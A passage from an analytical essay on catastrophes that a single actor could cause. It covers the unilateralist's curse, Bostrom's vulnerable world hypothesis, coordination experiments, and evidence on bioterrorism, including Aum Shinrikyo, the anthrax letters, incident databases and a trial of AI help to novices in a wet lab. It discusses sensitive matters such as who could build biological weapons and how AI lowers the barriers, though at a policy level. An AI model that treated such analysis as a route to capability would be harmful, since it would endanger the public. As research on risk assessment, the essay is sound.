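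Armstrong argues that the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated areas and new technologies. Leaded petrol went on sale in the 1920s, when governments could not catch the harm, so its designer should have been much more careful. People turn to voluntary restraint in these same situations, so his reply narrows the problem but leaves it in place for the cases that matter here.

The curse is milder than the standard model implies, because actors' errors are seldom independent. Actors read the same papers and trust the same experts. If errors were independent, the chance that at least one of five actors would wrongly go ahead would be 57.8%. It falls to about 41% if half the variance in each actor's error is common to all five, and to 15.9%, the same as for a single actor, if they all make the same error.

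Shared errors also make majority voting less effective. In the same half-shared case, a majority vote carries out the harmful act about 11% of the time, up from 3.1%. Another commenter on the LessWrong essay imagines that 90% of people take their opinion from one guru, so a vote would count the guru's judgement many times. The commenter suggests that people form their views independently and act together, which is close to Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for deference, "comply in action, defy in thought."

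### Actors who want something else

The principle of conformity applies only to people who care about the common good. A selfish actor might still follow part of it. If a company overestimates its own profit from a risky product, the winner's curse gives it a selfish reason to be more cautious. But if the profit is real and others bear the harm, a better estimate gives the company no such reason.

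Sharing information and voting do not stop a malicious actor, because that actor has not misjudged the effects of the act. The shared information may even help them cause harm. If four well-meaning actors vote against an act and a fifth wants the harm it would cause, the fifth can still do it.

### The vulnerable world

In a 2019 essay, Bostrom asks what would happen if a technology gave many people this power. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

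Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from preparing illegal acts, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

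Bostrom's main illustration, "easy nukes", is an imagined nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery. Once the secret was out, governments would struggle to remove the materials, because civilisation can hardly do without metal and broken glass would lie around for years. Nihilists, extortionists and people acting out of curiosity would destroy cities. In his optimistic version, harsh policing eventually brings this under control. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build the bombs any more. Real nuclear bombs need scarce materials, but the physicists of the 1930s had done nothing to ensure this.

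Threats of punishment would not be enough, because Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people. He also doubts that making people less destructive would help much. Suppose the number of willing people needed to ruin civilisation might be anywhere from one to a million, with each tenfold step equally likely. Halving the number of willing people then prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. That range covers about 0.3 of one of the six steps, or 5% of the probability. Bostrom's own estimate is that the risk would fall by 5% or 10%.

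As shown earlier, halving p, each actor's yearly chance of causing harm, roughly halves the risk, but only while the total risk is small. With 1,000 able actors and p at 1 in 10,000, halving p cuts the yearly risk from 9.5% to 4.9%. With 100,000 actors, it cuts the risk from almost 100% to 99.3%. Bostrom accepts that screening laboratory staff could make a real difference in the first few years, when a dangerous technique still needs specialists.

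He also favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, he wants researchers to avoid laser isotope separation, which could make bomb material easier to produce. Such voluntary restraint may give people time to build defences, but it offers no lasting protection if the defences are much harder to develop than the weapons.

Bostrom concludes that if a technology is already easy and widespread, states would need to intercept almost anyone who began preparing an attack. He imagines everybody wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. Software would analyse the recordings and alert officers to suspicious behaviour, and the officers could question the wearer or send a drone. At about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of the world's output.

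### Criticisms of the policing conclusion

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts the common claim that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs or computers. He has yet to see a data series that shows this trend for any of them. He also warns that extreme cases make a poor basis for general policy. His demand for data is fair, although data on past attacks could miss a sudden breakthrough, which is what Bostrom fears.

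Surveillance can itself become a catastrophe. The Effective Altruism Forum post *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that worldwide monitoring would make totalitarian rule more likely, including a kind that might never end. Whoever controlled such a system would also be a new single actor who could harm everybody without anyone else's consent and would be hard to remove. Supporters of monitoring would then have to show that a few controllers are less dangerous than the many people they watch.

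Bostrom says he leaves out most of the arguments against such policing because they are well known. A commenter on another forum essay, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, defends him against the charge of offering one solution for everything. The commenter quotes a passage in which Bostrom says that the strength of the case for surveillance depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. This is a much weaker claim than saying that states should build the system now. The case also depends on whether vaccines, protective equipment or other defences could protect people instead, which will differ between technologies.

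In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes two additions to Bostrom's list of remedies. Researchers could map which technologies lead to which others, to find the dangerous ones before anybody develops them. Societies could also oppose totalitarianism, which he believes produces many of the people who want destruction. He names the effect after a character in a Chinese novel who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. He worries that heavy surveillance could radicalise people in the same way.

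A good map of dangerous technologies would be very useful to an attacker, so parts of it would have to stay secret. The novel illustrates a mechanism but doesn't show how common it is. By Bostrom's argument, even greatly reducing the number of people willing to cause harm would do little once very many people had the means.

### How long a civilisation might last

The survival formula that Sotos uses is the at-least-one reasoning extended over y years. With E for the number of people or groups able to end a civilisation, and P for each one's yearly chance of doing so, the chance that it survives is:

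C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

Setting this probability to one half gives the median lifespan, the time by which a civilisation has a 50% chance of having ended. When P is small, the median is about 0.7/(E × P) years. If a million people have the ability (E) and P is one in a billion, that is about 700 years.

The calculation keeps E and P constant, which is doubtful for a technology that is getting cheaper. If E, the number of people able to cause harm, started at a million and doubled every ten years, the median would fall from about 700 years to about 56. Halving P would then add only ten years, because one more doubling of E would cancel it, whereas it would add 700 years if E were constant. Making people less dangerous therefore achieves much more if E also stops growing.

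P can be split into the share of able people who try in a given year and the chance that an attempt succeeds. Control over materials reduces the number of people who are able, while policing and vaccines make attempts less likely to succeed. For honest mistakes, the share who try is the share who misjudge the act, and better information or a vote can lower it.

The share of people who would deliberately cause harm has to be measured among those able to cause it. A survey of the general public could mislead, since years of training may filter out dangerous people, or a few may train because they want to do harm. Failed attempts are a further complication, because they may alert the police or teach the next attacker what to avoid.

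Suppose that 10,000 people are able to end a civilisation, 1 in 100,000 of them tries each year, and 1 attempt in 10 succeeds. The civilisation's median lifespan is then about 69 years. If each of the three inputs could be ten times higher or lower, the median could be anything from less than a month to 69,000 years.

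## Laboratory games: what groups do when one member can spoil the result

Economists who build models have to assume how people will behave. In laboratory games, they can observe how often a group reaches an outcome that all its members want when one careless member can spoil it.

### The minimum-effort game

The best known of these games works like the dikes on Anarchia. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published the classic study of it in 1990. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7, where higher numbers stand for more effort, without talking to the others. He then gets 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each point of the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents for each point of his own number. In dollars, the payoffs are:

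| Own number | Lowest is 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | – | – | – | – |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | – | – |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 | – |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.30 |

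If everyone picks 7, each player earns $1.30. A player who drops to 6 earns 10 cents less, so unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, nobody is tempted to cheat. But a player who picks 7 earns only 10 cents if anyone else picks 1, while picking 1 guarantees 70 cents.

Suppose a player expects each of the others to pick either 7 or 1. He should pick 7 only if he thinks there is more than a 50% chance that all of them will. He therefore needs to be more than 50% sure of his partner if he has only one, but more than 95% sure of each of them if there are 15.

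*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) pooled results from several studies of the game. The table shows where groups stood in the fifth round, and its last column applies the calculation above to each group size.

| Players per group | Number of groups | Lowest number was 7 | Lowest number was 1 | Trust needed in each other player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
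| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% | 50% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% | 71% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% | 87% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% | 91% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% | about 95% |

Most pairs reached the best outcome, and nearly all groups of six or more reached the worst. Much of the change occurs when a third player is added. In all seven groups of 14 to 16, which come from the 1990 study, the lowest number was 1 from the fourth round onwards. Even pairs in that study did well only when the same two people played together every round.

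Van Huyck and colleagues also removed the charge for picking a number above the lowest, and players quickly moved to 7. When the charge came back, the numbers fell sharply again, although the players had just seen one another pick 7. Paying for people's precautions may therefore work only while the payments last.

### How common failure is

In *When and Why?* (2007), Devetag and Ortmann reviewed the experiments that followed the 1990 study and concluded that failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Researchers found many ways to help groups succeed, such as making the best outcome more rewarding, spreading the same money over more rounds so that players risked less by experimenting, and letting players announce what they intended to pick. Charging people to take part also worked, presumably because someone who pays to play expects the others to pick high numbers.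 Devetag and Ortmann add that people outside the laboratory can usually talk, meet again and see what others do, so the original game was unusually harsh.

Devetag and Ortmann's review shows convincingly that failure is avoidable, but is less convincing on how rare it is. Some of its best evidence comes from two-person games, where each player has to trust only one other person at a time. In one experiment, people in groups of eight played 75 rounds in pairs with changing payoffs, and by the end they picked the cooperative option about 90% of the time or more. Talking also seems to help less as groups grow. Riedl and colleagues report that communication and leadership reliably helped only very small groups. Devetag and Ortmann accept that a summary of experiments can hardly settle how widespread failure is.

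### Growing a group slowly

Weber suspected that large organisations can succeed because few of them start large. In his experiment, two students played several rounds before others joined, nearly always one at a time, until there were 12. Everyone knew the schedule in advance. In nine sessions, newcomers could see the lowest number from every earlier round, and in three they could not. Five more groups started with all 12 players.

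All five groups that started large fell to 1. So did the three that grew without showing newcomers the history, and they got there by the time they had eight members. The nine groups whose newcomers knew the history did better:

- three kept the lowest number at 7 throughout their growth and for at least two rounds with all 12 players;
- two held at 5 and 3 for most of their time at full size;
- one arrived at full size with 4 and then fell to 1;
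- three had already fallen to 1 when the twelfth player joined.

This is an improvement on earlier large groups, none of which had held at 7, but slow growth still failed more often than it fully succeeded. There were also so few groups that, if each counts as one observation, a difference at least this large between the nine groups and the five that started large would arise by chance nearly one time in ten.

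People may not realise how slowly they need to grow a group. In a related experiment, Weber let four players decide how fast their groups grew, and all four grew them too fast at first. Two of them started again more slowly and built groups of 12 that held at 6 and 7.

A profession that trains its members before giving them access to dangerous materials can do something similar. This is much harder when a technology spreads because it is getting cheaper, since nobody controls how fast newcomers arrive or what they learn about the people before them. Weber's method also doesn't help a group that is already large and doing badly.

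### Choosing partners

Riedl and colleagues let players decide whom to play with. In each of 30 rounds, a player picked a number and named the people he wanted as partners, and two players became partners only if both agreed. His payoff depended on the lowest number picked by him or any of his partners. It also shrank in proportion if he had fewer partners, so refusing people meant giving up part of it.

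| Group size and rule | Number of groups | Average number picked | Average lowest number | Group's average earnings per round, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, everyone plays together | 8 | 4.00 | 2.93 | 630 |
| 8, players choose partners | 10 | 6.85 | 6.27 | 913 |
| 24, everyone plays together | 3 | 1.78 | 1.00 | 1,493 |
| 24, players choose partners | 3 | 6.83 | 5.41 | 2,444 |

Choosing partners raised earnings by 45% in the groups of 8 and by 64% in the groups of 24. With this choice, nine of the ten groups of 8 and two of the three groups of 24 settled on 7 within about ten rounds. Without it, three of the eight groups of 8 also reached 7 for a while.

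The improvement came from exclusion. Players who had picked a higher number than their lowest-contributing partner dropped that partner 38.5% of the time. They almost never dropped anyone who had picked a number at least as high as their own. After being dropped, about 72% of the lowest contributors picked a higher number, and the other players usually took them back. Players dropped partners even though doing so reduced their own immediate earnings in about half of cases.

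In each round from the ninth to the last, at least 71 of the 72 people in the three large groups picked 7, but one person in one group kept returning to lower numbers. Some members of his group eventually refused to play with him again.

Once the other players had excluded a member, he could no longer reduce their earnings. Single-actor harm is different, because an excluded person can still cause it. A virus that escapes from a careless laboratory can infect scientists who shun that laboratory, and a company expelled from an industry programme can keep running its factories. Exclusion protects the others only when it also takes away the means of doing harm, for example when suppliers refuse to sell to a dangerous customer. Otherwise, the threat of exclusion may still influence people who value their colleagues or customers, but not someone who can manage without them.

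### Fines

When people cannot shut someone out, they may still be able to punish him. Researchers usually study this with a public-goods game, in which players put money into a common fund and the experimenter multiplies it and divides it equally among them. In a version that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter popularized in 2000, players see what the others gave and can pay to fine them. Many do, and the fines can keep contributions high.

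Real punishment is less predictable than this. In *The cost of noise* (Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak, 2021), 80 groups of four played 20 rounds for money. Each player received 10 units a round, and the experimenters doubled whatever went into the fund. In the reliable version, each unit a player spent on a fine took 3 units from its target. In the least reliable version, it took anything from 0 to 6 units, still averaging 3.

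Unreliable fines halved the share of players who gave at least 8 of their 10 units, from 62% with reliable fines to 31%. Players also spent more on fining one another, and average earnings fell from 10.1 units a round to 5.6. Each player would have earned 10 if everyone had kept their money and fined nobody, so unreliable fines left players much worse off than if they had never tried to cooperate. Reliable fines persuaded people to contribute, but fining used up almost the whole gain.

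Some players fined people who had given more than they themselves had given. Spending on such fines rose from 0.42 to 0.93 units a round under the least reliable version. Revenge probably explains part of it, because players spent more on fines after others had fined them. A company or state that considers a penalty arbitrary might also retaliate against those who support the rules.

When one actor can cause the harm alone, punishment is also limited because it comes afterwards. It can deter someone who fears it, but it cannot undo an epidemic. In practice, people would have to be fined for carelessness before it caused harm, which requires inspectors who can find it.

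### Reaching a target together

In the games described so far, a bad result means a smaller payoff. In collective-risk games, the group may lose everything if it falls short of a target. *Assessing the impact of costly punishment and group size* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes such a game, played by students at a Chinese university in groups of 2, 5 and 10. Each student started with 20 units and could give 0, 1 or 2 of them in each of ten rounds. If the group gave an average of at least 10 units per member, they all kept their remaining units. If it gave less, there was a 50% chance that they all lost them.

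Without fines, students gave an average of 7.6 units in the pairs, 4.8 in the groups of five and 4.0 in the groups of ten. Only 10% of the groups of five reached the target. Jiang and colleagues report the same success rate from a 2008 study by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, which used groups of six and the same 50% chance of loss. In that study, groups reached the target more often when the chance of loss was higher.

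Giving nothing was, on average, as good for a group's members as reaching the target. Each member of a group that gave nothing had a 50% chance of keeping 20 units, an average of 10, which is also what each member kept if everyone paid their share. The groups that did worst gave a lot but fell just short of the target, so their members gave up units and still risked losing the rest. People deciding whether to join a voluntary agreement may reasonably fear that they too will make sacrifices without preventing the harm.

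Jiang and colleagues then added a possible fine of 3 units for any student who gave nothing in a round. The group split a cost of 1 unit for each fine. When the fine was certain, average contributions rose to just over 10 units in the larger groups, and every group of ten reached the target. Less certain fines also raised contributions, but usually too little to reach the target. In groups of five, fines made little difference to the outcome unless their probability was above about 80%. Students who gave nothing tended to underestimate how likely a fine was.

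This game is easier than one in which a single member can cause the disaster. Each student may give up to 20 units, so the others can make up the difference if one gives nothing. Most groups of five still failed when there were no fines. The results are therefore evidence about free riding in the face of a disaster, and they probably understate how hard it is to avoid one when nobody can make up for a member's failure.

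### Larger groups that cooperated more

Some experiments have instead found that people give more in larger groups. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* (Barcelo and Capraro, 2014) reports an experiment in which people recruited online each received 10 cents and played once. For every cent someone gave, each member of the group received half a cent. People gave an average of 6.9 cents in groups of 40, compared with 3.9 cents in groups of four.

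The reason is probably that a gift did more good in the larger group. One cent produced 20 cents of benefit among 40 people but only 2 cents among four. Barcelo and Capraro also ran a game in which giving up 10 cents produced 30 cents for the other players to divide, however many there were. In that game, 41% of people cooperated in pairs but only 26% in groups of 11.

*Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect* (Capraro and Barcelo, 2015) reports a follow-up experiment with 1,195 people that tested a case in between. Each of the first ten people to cooperate added to everyone's benefit, and any beyond the tenth added nothing. Across 12 group sizes from 3 to 100, cooperation rose by about 1.9 percentage points for each additional member up to 15, then fell by about 0.2 points for each member beyond that.

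Other studies also give mixed results. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, cite a study of 1,110 people in groups of 10, 40 and 100, in which the larger groups contributed more. In another study they cite, groups of eight gave more than groups of four when the return to each person was low, and less when it was high. In their own experiment, they used repeated prisoner's dilemmas with two to nine players and kept the main payoffs the same for every group size, including the gain from being the only player to cheat. Cooperation still fell as the groups grew, which they attribute to greater uncertainty about what the others would do.

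Larger groups thus seem to cooperate more when additional members make each contribution more valuable. When one actor is enough to cause harm, additional members usually make each member's restraint less valuable, as in the earlier example of firms with a dangerous product. The encouraging results are relevant to funding vaccines or safety research, where contributions add up, but they are a poor guide to whether 40 laboratories will all be careful.

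### From the laboratory to real dangers

The players in these games had little to lose. Those in Riedl and colleagues' groups of 8 earned about €15 on average, and the online players earned cents. Higher stakes might make people more careful, but they would also increase the loss from trusting someone unreliable.

The games also give people many chances to learn from mistakes that do little harm. A group that does badly for five rounds and perfectly for the next 25 counts as a success, whereas one bad round may be enough to start an epidemic. Even successful groups had lapses. In six of the ten groups of 8 that could choose partners, someone picked a lower number near the end of the game, and in five of those six only one person did.

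No player earned more by making the group fail, and apart from the occasional spiteful fine, nobody seems to have tried to. A malicious player in the minimum-effort game could pick 1 in every round, and neither slow growth nor better communication would prevent it.

The minimum-effort game also leaves out honest error. Every player knows that 7 is the best number for the group, so the game cannot test the unilateralist's curse. A suitable experiment would give each player a private, imperfect estimate of whether some act would help or harm the group, and let any player carry it out alone. Researchers could vary the number of players to see whether people become more cautious in larger groups, as Bostrom and colleagues say they should, and add a vote to see whether it prevents as many mistakes as the theory predicts.

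## How many people could and would cause the harm: incident records, trials and forecasts

Laboratory games cannot show how many people are able to cause a catastrophe, or how likely each of them is to do it. A deliberate attack requires both the ability and the wish to cause harm. A virologist may have every skill an attack requires but no wish to hurt anyone, and a cult that wants to end the world may be unable to grow the right bacteria. The number of people who are able to attack, or who want to, is therefore weak evidence of the risk when taken alone.

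### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, ran the largest known biological weapons programme outside a government. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult grew out of a yoga studio and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* puts its assets at more than $1 billion. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on parliamentary elections and won hardly any votes, which seems to have persuaded its leader, Shoko Asahara, to try to bring about the apocalypse he had been predicting. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had studied virology at doctoral level.

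The biological work failed. Cult members produced an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid that they hoped contained botulinum toxin, a powerful poison, and sprayed it from trucks at targets that included the Japanese parliament and an airport. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, not even a member who had slipped into a fermenting tank and nearly drowned. They later tried anthrax, but apparently had only a vaccine strain. Bleek thinks the cult probably never obtained dangerous microbes, and that several other obstacles would have stopped it even if it had.

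The cult had more success with chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995 members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016). *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews with former leaders of the cult. At the study's launch, co-author Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, explained the difference by saying that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

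Aum is good evidence that money and a relevant degree are not enough. It is weaker evidence about what a competent group could do, since much of the failure came from bungling. It also shows that a group's membership can greatly overstate how many people are willing to cause harm. About a dozen of the cult's 10,000 members personally carried out its crimes, and many who worked in its weapons plants probably did not know what they were helping to make. Those dozen kept going after every failure. Neighbours complained about a foul smell during one anthrax release and the police took samples, but nobody tested the samples until after the subway attack.

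### The anthrax letters

In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States and sickened 17 others. The Justice Department and the FBI closed their investigation in 2010, finding that Bruce Ivins, a long-time anthrax researcher at the US Army's infectious disease institute, had planned and carried out the attacks alone. Ivins died in July 2008, before prosecutors had charged him, so no court tested the case. A 2011 National Academies review found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, though investigators had also relied on other evidence.

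If the finding is right, one trained person with authorised access did what a rich cult could not. Rules that keep dangerous material from outsiders would not have stopped him, because his employer had given him the material and the training. His case also suggests that training does not filter out everyone who might do harm.

### Counting incidents

Researchers at the University of Maryland keep a database of cases in which non-state actors used, tried to use or plotted to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, mostly for ideological reasons. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, reports 593 such cases between 1990 and 2024. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, about eight a year, which killed at least 546 people. Only 28 involved a biological agent. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt on record has used a toxin, which does not spread from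 person to person.

In *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (2023), Tin, Cheng and colleagues used an earlier version of the same database and counted 980 deaths up to 2020, including 19 in cases involving biological agents. The totals probably differ because Binder counts only deaths from the agents themselves.

Other counts of biological incidents are of the same order of magnitude. *From pandemics to preparedness* cites 33 terrorist attacks in the 50 years to 2019, or about two every three years. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports estimates of 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year, many of them hoaxes or threats. These are base rates for small attacks such as poisonings, and they are weak evidence of how often anyone would release a virus that could kill millions.

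At least 43% of the attacks in the records took place during an active insurgency. Binder finds that attackers generally lack chemical or biological skills, and that the sophisticated biological cases all involved criminal insiders. The researchers could establish the education of 148 of the 541 individuals in a companion database, and 54 of those 148 had done some postgraduate study. The share among all 541 is probably lower, because newspapers are more likely to mention a doctorate than the lack of one.

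Would-be attackers also switch weapons. Of 32 plots that the plotters are known to have abandoned, 12 led to a plot with conventional weapons. This helps explain why biological attacks are so rare, since someone who wants to kill can usually find an easier way. If biological attacks became the easier option, some people who now choose bombs might switch to them, even if no one became more violent.

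A smaller database covers 71 purely criminal events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, that caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. Many of the larger tolls were unintended, because the culprits did not know or did not care how many people they would hurt.

Both databases rely on public sources, so they miss plots that governments have kept secret. They also contain many American cases, probably because American court records are unusually open.

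### Computer crime

Many people are already able and willing to commit computer crime. The FBI received roughly 860,000 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of more than $16 billion. Criminals can buy the tools, attack from a country that will not extradite them, and try again the next day if they fail. They also make money from these crimes, whereas few people could expect to profit from starting an epidemic.

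AI lets such people do more. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to automate most of a spying campaign against about 30 targets, and had broken into a few of them. Both accounts come from Anthropic, which sells the model but had little reason to invent them.

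So many people carry out cyberattacks that some strike every day, however restrained everyone else is. People protect themselves by repairing software and keeping backups. It is still uncertain how much damage the worst single attack could do. In biology, the main uncertainty is whether anyone is both able and willing to cause the harm.

### Can written instructions replace practice?

Sceptics about biological terrorism stress tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that even well-funded state programmes struggled when they lacked experienced teams, or when secrecy and poor management kept scientists from learning from one another. Kathleen Vogel found in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2012) that well-known experiments, such as the laboratory synthesis of poliovirus,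 depended on practical skill that the published papers did not convey. If they are right, far fewer people could carry out an attack than could read the instructions for one.

The sceptics can also point out that past predictions have been poor. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after 1995, senior American figures predicted a mass-casualty attack with weapons of mass destruction within five or ten years. The 284 attacks in Binder's data killed a few hundred people in total over 35 years.

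Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks this record is a poor guide to the future. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he estimates that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates could follow the simplest published methods for making a virus. He starts with the roughly 2,500 virology doctorates awarded in the United States over 20 years, adds at least three times as many scientists in neighbouring fields who also work with viruses, and multiplies by three because the United States trains about a third of the world's total.

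Esvelt replies that scientists now write detailed protocols to make tacit knowledge unnecessary. He says a typical advance becomes accessible to other leading laboratories in about one year, to undergraduates in five, and to high-school students in 12 or 13. Endo failed with the methods of the early 1990s, but Esvelt believes someone with the same training and resources would almost certainly do better today.

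The sceptics' best reply is that a doctorate does not prove someone could complete a secret project alone, because it is earned in a supplied laboratory with colleagues to ask for help. Esvelt's figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on today's experts than to a count of people ready to act. People may also become able to buy practical skill. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, automated laboratories will remove the need for years of hands-on training. That would weaken the main barrier the sceptics cite, although the companies that run such laboratories could refuse dangerous work.

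Esvelt says that nobody yet knows of a virus that would credibly cause a new pandemic. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Esvelt (2021) put the number of actors with access to a pandemic weapon at zero, but expected it to reach the thousands soon. If a publication identified a virus capable of causing a pandemic, the number could jump within days, without anyone learning a new skill.

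Esvelt guesses that more than 1,000 "zealots" worldwide want mass death and cannot be deterred, though most are incapable of original research. If Bostrom's figure of one undeterrable person in a million held for trained people, a group of 30,000 of them would most likely contain none. But Endo and probably Ivins used their training to attack others, so the share among trained people may be higher.

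### A trial with novices

The argument about written instructions can be partly tested. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a working laboratory to attempt harmless tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The only training covered safety and the use of AI models. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of the time, without their usual safety filters. The scorers did not know which group each sample came from.

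Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful. The AI group did somewhat better at keeping cells alive (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%) and got further through nearly all the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

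So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

The participants' behaviour gives some support to the sceptics. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show the hand movements. People who used AI more did no better at keeping cells alive, the only task with enough successes to test for a link. The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments to choose, and novices may not have noticed the errors.

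The researchers had expected keeping cells alive to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it without one. The 6.6% figure is not negligible either, if it means that one novice in 15 can teach himself all three core tasks in eight weeks. But it probably overstates what a novice could do alone, since the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not require participants to combine the steps into a whole project.

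The models date from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are much more capable, so Hong and colleagues' warning against treating their result as a worst case matters more now. The trial also leaves out trained biologists, who may gain most from AI because they can ask precise questions and recognise wrong answers. A well-funded group can hire several of them. A finding that AI barely helps novices is therefore not evidence that experts would gain as little.

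### What forecasters expect

No trial can measure willingness, so researchers have asked people to estimate the overall risk. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The experts expected mandatory screening of DNA orders, combined with safeguards on AI models, to remove most of that increase.

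By mid-2025 leading models were already outperforming experts on tests of this kind, but they gave little help to the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial. Either the tests are a poor measure of how much models help in practice, or the added risk comes from people more skilled than those novices.

The institute also asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these median predictions for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks:

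| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. There were only 17 virologists, so their larger error may be due to chance.

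After learning the results, the respondents lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7%, roughly double the original estimate, if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They evidently believe that much of the risk does not depend on novices' skill, which is reasonable because the question covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

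Their estimates also moved closer together in the second survey. In the first, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. This convergence is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results before answering again.

### A bet that was hard to settle

In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Pinker argued that few people want senseless destruction, because if many did, bombings and sabotage would happen every day in every city.

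Covid-19 then caused far more than a million casualties. Rees won the bet if the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, but Pinker won if it came from animals. UnHerd noted in 2021 that the bet was still unsettled after its deadline. Late in 2024 the science writer Matt Ridley, who favours the laboratory explanation, expected that Rees would have to pay and thought this would be the wrong result. Pinker (2024), in *The inside story of my Covid bio bet*, replied that a scientist should keep revising his beliefs as evidence arrives, whereas a bet needs a fixed criterion and a deadline.

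Even a clear win for Rees would have been little evidence of malice, because an accident shows carelessness rather than a wish to cause harm. Pinker's point about daily bombings holds whether or not Rees won, but it concerns the general public rather than the few people with the means to start a pandemic.

### Why the estimates stay wide

Bleek knows of only two attempts by non-state actors to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon: Aum's and the anthrax letters. Binder's data include no others since 2011. Two attempts in 35 years average out to one every 17 or 18 years. But if attempts occur at random at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from one every five years to one every 145 years.

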